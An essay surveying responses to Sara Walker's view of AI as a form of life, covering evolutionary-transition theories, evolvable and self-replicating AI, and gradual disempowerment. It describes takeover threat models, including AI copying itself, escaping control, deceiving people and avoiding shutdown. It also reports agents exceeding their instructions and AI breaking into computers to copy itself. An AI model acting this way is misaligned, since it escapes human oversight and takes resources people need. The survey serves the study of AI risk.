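The few replies that name Walker mostly praise her view of AI or report it without judging it. The arguments that test it best come from people who weren't writing about her. Like her, several of them think that AI grew out of evolution or forms one system with people, but some of them are far more worried than she is.

### Replies to Walker herself

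Lex Fridman raised only mild objections when he and Walker talked on his podcast in 2024, and she agreed with his point about predators and prey. She also told him that defining life means no longer treating the individual as what matters, and that societies might now be more alive than the people in them. Her concern therefore differs from that of anyone who fears a takeover, because a society could stay alive in her sense while the people in it lost all say over their lives.

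Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of Noema, the magazine that published Walker's essay, was much warmer in *From Biosphere To Technosphere*. He compares her with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit paleontologist who thought that communication technology would wrap the planet in a "noosphere", or sphere of reason. He also mentions the novelist Hao Jingfang, who has imagined smart cities developing minds of their own. Gardels thinks these similarities suggest that Walker "is onto something big". But they don't make her idea more likely to be true, and Gardels doesn't discuss takeover.

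*Is AI squeezing the life out of data-capturing human workers*, a 2023 commentary, discusses Walker's essay alongside another Noema piece, by Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru. They describe the people who prepare data for AI companies, including Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who supply selfies for facial recognition. Many of these workers get their instructions in English, which they may not speak, and can lose the job if they misunderstand. The commentary doesn't choose between the two essays, but they are in tension, because Walker's technosphere includes both the refugee and the company, and treating them as one system doesn't show which of them gives the orders.

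### Others who reject the lone agent

The social scientists Henry Farrell and James Evans, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reached a view like Walker's without relying on her work. In their 2025 *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that thinking of large models as intelligent agents is a mistake. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. A market price, for example, sums up many facts about supply and demand that no buyer needs to understand. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is in effect dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

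This is close to Walker's "collective intelligence in a box", but it doesn't depend on a theory of life. Farrell and colleagues are also more cautious than Walker. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't become an agent, and they would debate such systems separately, whereas Walker intends her objection to apply to future AI as well.

But later developments have undermined their claim about existing models. They wrote that large models "simply sample and generate text and images", and that making them bigger wouldn't turn them into agents. Developers have since built agents around these models and trained them on long tasks, and by September 2026 OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions. You can still call such a system a cultural technology, but you can no longer infer from this that it won't act.

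A technology can also do great harm without being an agent. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few variables and gave little attention to housing before the crash of 2008. They point out that protections like deposit insurance exist only because people worked hard for them.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, names Walker in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, and agrees with her that AI is another form of the process we call life. He also thinks that general AI has already arrived and that humanity as a group has long been superintelligent. People collectively make flush toilets, for example, even though most city dwellers couldn't explain how one works.

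Like Walker, he calls AI a major evolutionary transition. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry developed this idea in 1995 and listed eight such transitions, from molecules gathering in compartments to human language. In a major transition, things that used to replicate separately can now replicate only as part of a larger whole. They also divide up the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. People can still have children without AI's help, so AI doesn't yet meet the replication condition.

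Agüera y Arcas points out that complex cells didn't replace bacteria, which supports Walker's claim that life keeps its past. But he sees a risk in depending on new partners. For example, a nuclear explosion high above the United States could destroy most of its electronics. The country would have coped in 1924, when half of American households had no electricity, but he thinks mass death would follow quickly today.

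He disagrees with Walker about agents. He thinks AIs are going "from being tool-like to being agents in their own right", and he welcomes this because agents are more useful. He doesn't expect them to take over, since he regards the struggle to be on top as a habit of apes. He says it makes little sense to ask whether the farmer is the boss of the wheat or the other way around.

Wheat is an odd example to reassure people with. Agüera y Arcas takes it from the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argued that farming did terrible damage to people's health and freedom. Nobody was in charge of this, and by Agüera y Arcas's own account most people escaped the misery only in the last century or two.

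His better argument against the fear of extinction is that it treats intelligence as the pursuit of a single number. If intelligence worked like that, he says, the fear would be justified. He cites experiments from 1969 in which the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly bigger prize and slightly worse odds than the last. People tended to prefer the bigger prize at each step, but when they compared the first gamble with the last, they preferred the better odds. No single score for each gamble could produce those choices.

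That problem doesn't affect Nate Soares's argument for AI takeover, which doesn't assume that a clever system must be a perfect maximizer. A person with muddled preferences can still want more money and object to being locked up, and an AI with muddled goals could likewise gather resources and avoid shutdown.

### What would make humans and AI one individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have looked more closely at what it would take for humans and AI to become a single individual. Their argument, published in the journal PNAS in September 2025, isn't a reply to Walker. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprints the opening, where they explain that in this kind of transition, separate units become parts of a larger individual, and selection then acts on the whole. Their main example is the complex cell, which began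 as a partnership between two microbes.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, a follow-up that doesn't discuss Walker either, gives the conditions. Human–AI combinations would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their differences as combinations. He considers three ways this might come about:

- AI persists without reproducing. Companies keep retraining it, and it changes the conditions in which people live and have children. Today's language models roughly fit this description. It could prepare the way for a new individual, but it doesn't create one, because the combination has no offspring.
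- AI reproduces and evolves by itself, then forms lasting partnerships with people. The partners could have conflicting interests, so they would need ways to police each other.
- Children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey had suggested in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that a society might give every child a system copied from the ones the parents used.

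He also describes a route through business, in which a company could store its routines and decisions in an AI system, then copy the system into a new office that recruits its own staff. Offices that copied well would spread, and they would tend to keep workers who followed the system's instructions.

By these standards Walker's technosphere isn't an individual, because there is only one of it and it has no offspring. She told Fridman that life might one day copy itself onto another planet "so the whole structure can reproduce itself", but it hasn't yet. Bodies are good at restraining their cells partly because of selection, since animals whose cells grew out of control left fewer descendants. No population of rival technospheres has gone through such selection, so we have no evolutionary reason to expect this one to keep its parts from harming each other. Walker's essay also draws on the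 Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life regulates the planet, and Richard Dawkins made much the same objection to that hypothesis in 1982.

Becoming one individual with AI might not help people. One of the two microbes gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which holds most of the genes and controls the rest of the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate. He adds that AI's origin within our own lineage "would confer no protection", because selection would act on the combined individual regardless of where its parts came from.

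Rainey doesn't mention Walker but directly answers her argument that AI isn't a rival because it shares a history with humans. Rainey accepts the shared history but finds that it implies nothing about who ends up in charge.

In his second example, the new thing doesn't stay part of the old one. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread from animal to animal. Each began as an animal's own cells and became a separate, parasitic lineage. So even if "species" is the wrong word for AI now, something that comes from inside a lineage can still become a rival to it.

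Hochberg is calmer about such a change. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he considers it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in past transitions the parts lost some autonomy but more stable forms of life resulted. That is true, but he judges success by the stability of the whole, and people, presumably unlike mitochondria, might mind becoming parts of one.

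*Cognition spaces* (2026) raises a similar worry, that selection could come to shape human-AI pairs through pressures people don't understand. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a combination could count as one individual in evolution without having one mind. So Walker would need to show separately that the emerging planetary system is "brain-like", as her essay describes it.

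### AI that evolves by itself

Szathmáry, whose work on major transitions Walker cites in *AI Is Life*, is more alarmed than Rainey. He wrote *Evolvable AI*, which PNAS published in April 2026, with the evolutionary biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They were not answering Walker, but the press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, uses "species" for AI, the word that upsets her. In the release, titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry warns of a major transition in which evolving AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

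Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide which AI systems to copy, as farmers decide which cows to breed. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves with inherited differences, and nobody chooses which copies survive. The systems that spread best become common, including ones that steal resources or get around restrictions.

Something like the ecosystem scenario has already happened on a small scale. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes one of the researchers' examples, a program called Tierra that the biologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small programs in Tierra competed for memory and processor time. Some evolved into parasites that lacked copying instructions and used their neighbors' instead. The neighbors evolved resistance, and then parasites of the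 parasites appeared. Ray hadn't written any of this behavior into the programs.

Müller and colleagues expect harm mainly in the ecosystem scenario. AI and people need some of the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently would eventually take what people need to live. It wouldn't have to be smarter than us; even the rabies virus can change the behavior of the mammals it infects. And if people controlled the copying imperfectly, the systems that escaped control would be the ones that multiplied, just as bacteria that survive antibiotics do.

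Müller and colleagues don't think breeding is entirely safe, either. Farmers selected cows for milk and calm temperaments, which don't help a cow escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which helps a system deceive people and escape. So they want people to keep complete control over the copying of AI, for example by approving every case in which a system deploys or hosts itself.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had made the selection argument earlier in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Like Walker, he rejected the picture of a single isolated machine, which he described as the view that the only AI that matters is the one in the top laboratory's server room. He expected many AI agents to act in the world at once, but he thought this would be dangerous too, because competition among them would favor selfish behavior.

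The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this danger is further off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he compares today's AI to a domesticated animal, because people choose what to keep and can choose obedience. He and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich earlier argued that the more selection is guided by intelligent planning, the less it resembles natural selection, so even ruthless competition between companies needn't produce selfish AI. They agree that AI reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

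Boudry's argument would help Walker, but it depends on the distinction between design and natural selection, which she plays down. She treats them as two forms of one process. If the difference between them keeps AI tame, it matters more than what they have in common.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge complex AI only by how it behaves, so they may miss rare and catastrophic faults. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked, or broke into other computers to do so. Only a few months earlier, they had written in their original paper that no known agent was capable of full self-replication.

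A model that copies itself in an experiment is still far from evolving in the wild. A large model would have to find expensive computers, keep them running without its owners noticing, and pass on useful changes. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution didn't cause the copying, and argue for acting before it can. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reasonably ask that someone first work out how to measure when a system has become able to evolve.

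### Gradual disempowerment

Walker couldn't say what, apart from very bad human actors, might shift the balance from people to technology. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that would shift it, though the paper wasn't a reply to her. Its argument doesn't require a lone superintelligence or an AI that seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but the researchers think a less obvious reason is more important, which is that these systems can't run without people. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and you can pay for it because somebody needs your work too. In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending, and about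 60% of GDP has gone to labor for over a century.

AI could undo this arrangement step by step:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies that insist on human workers and human oversight lose business to companies that don't.
2. People and employers stop paying for training in skills that AI will soon have, so human workers fall further behind.
3. Wages shrink, and workers have less money to spend. The economy responds less to what they want.
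4. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits. They have less reason to listen to citizens whose work they no longer tax.
5. AI produces more of the culture, and even the companionship, that people used to provide for each other. It can influence what people believe and make it harder for them to organize.
6. The companies that profit use their money to shape laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people.

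Earlier machines also took people's jobs, but they did narrow tasks, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could do that other work too.

Agüera y Arcas retells a story by the futurist Martin Ford that begins in a similar way. Helpful aliens land and offer to work for nothing. Any company that refuses them goes under, and soon hardly anyone has a job. The economy then collapses because nobody can afford to buy anything. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stranger outcome, in which the economy keeps growing but more and more of it goes into things like computing centers that serve other AI systems.

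People might even get richer for a while. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share people control falls from all of it to a fifth. They would have twice as much as before but much less influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

This argument turns one of Walker's reassurances into a reason for worry. She said that people maintain much of the balance of the technosphere for now. Kulveit and colleagues would agree, and they think it's a large part of why the system treats people tolerably. The argument also implies that making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't be enough, because companies with perfectly obedient AI could together still leave most people with no influence.

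Their main claim is hard to test, because no society has ever managed without its people's work. The closest examples are states that live on oil, several of which are rich and largely ignore what their citizens want. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive for quite a while if they are there first. Oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, so the problem may be worse in a society that needs no one's work.

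The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out conflict. He says they include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows things down, so society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. People interpret events and react to them, sometimes in advance, and a rumor that a bank will fail can make it fail. Jedlička thinks that, in a similar way, some of the most serious disruption may come from people reacting to the expectation of powerful AI, and not only from the AI itself.

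He is surely right that people would fight back. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies replacing workers would also gain influence over the governments and media that might stop them. People's usual ways of fighting back also depend on somebody needing them. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, lost. Later workers did much better through unions, because factories still needed workers and a strike cost the owners money. A strike by people whom AI has already replaced wouldn't cost anybody much. Votes would still count, so the timing of any resistance matters.

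Later researchers have mostly tried to make the scenario more precise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to people losing their jobs and being unable to afford basic needs. It treats the harm as unintentional and spread over many systems, so much of the remedy would be to manage how society adopts AI and ensure that people have enough to live on.

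*Instrumental succession* (August 2026) returns to Walker's starting point. It rejects the usual division between AI and humanity because language models are made of human thought, and it describes a merger of the two that has already started. This is consistent with Walker's view, but the paper adds that a small number of powerful people and companies are setting the terms of the merger, often without much thought and without asking anyone else.
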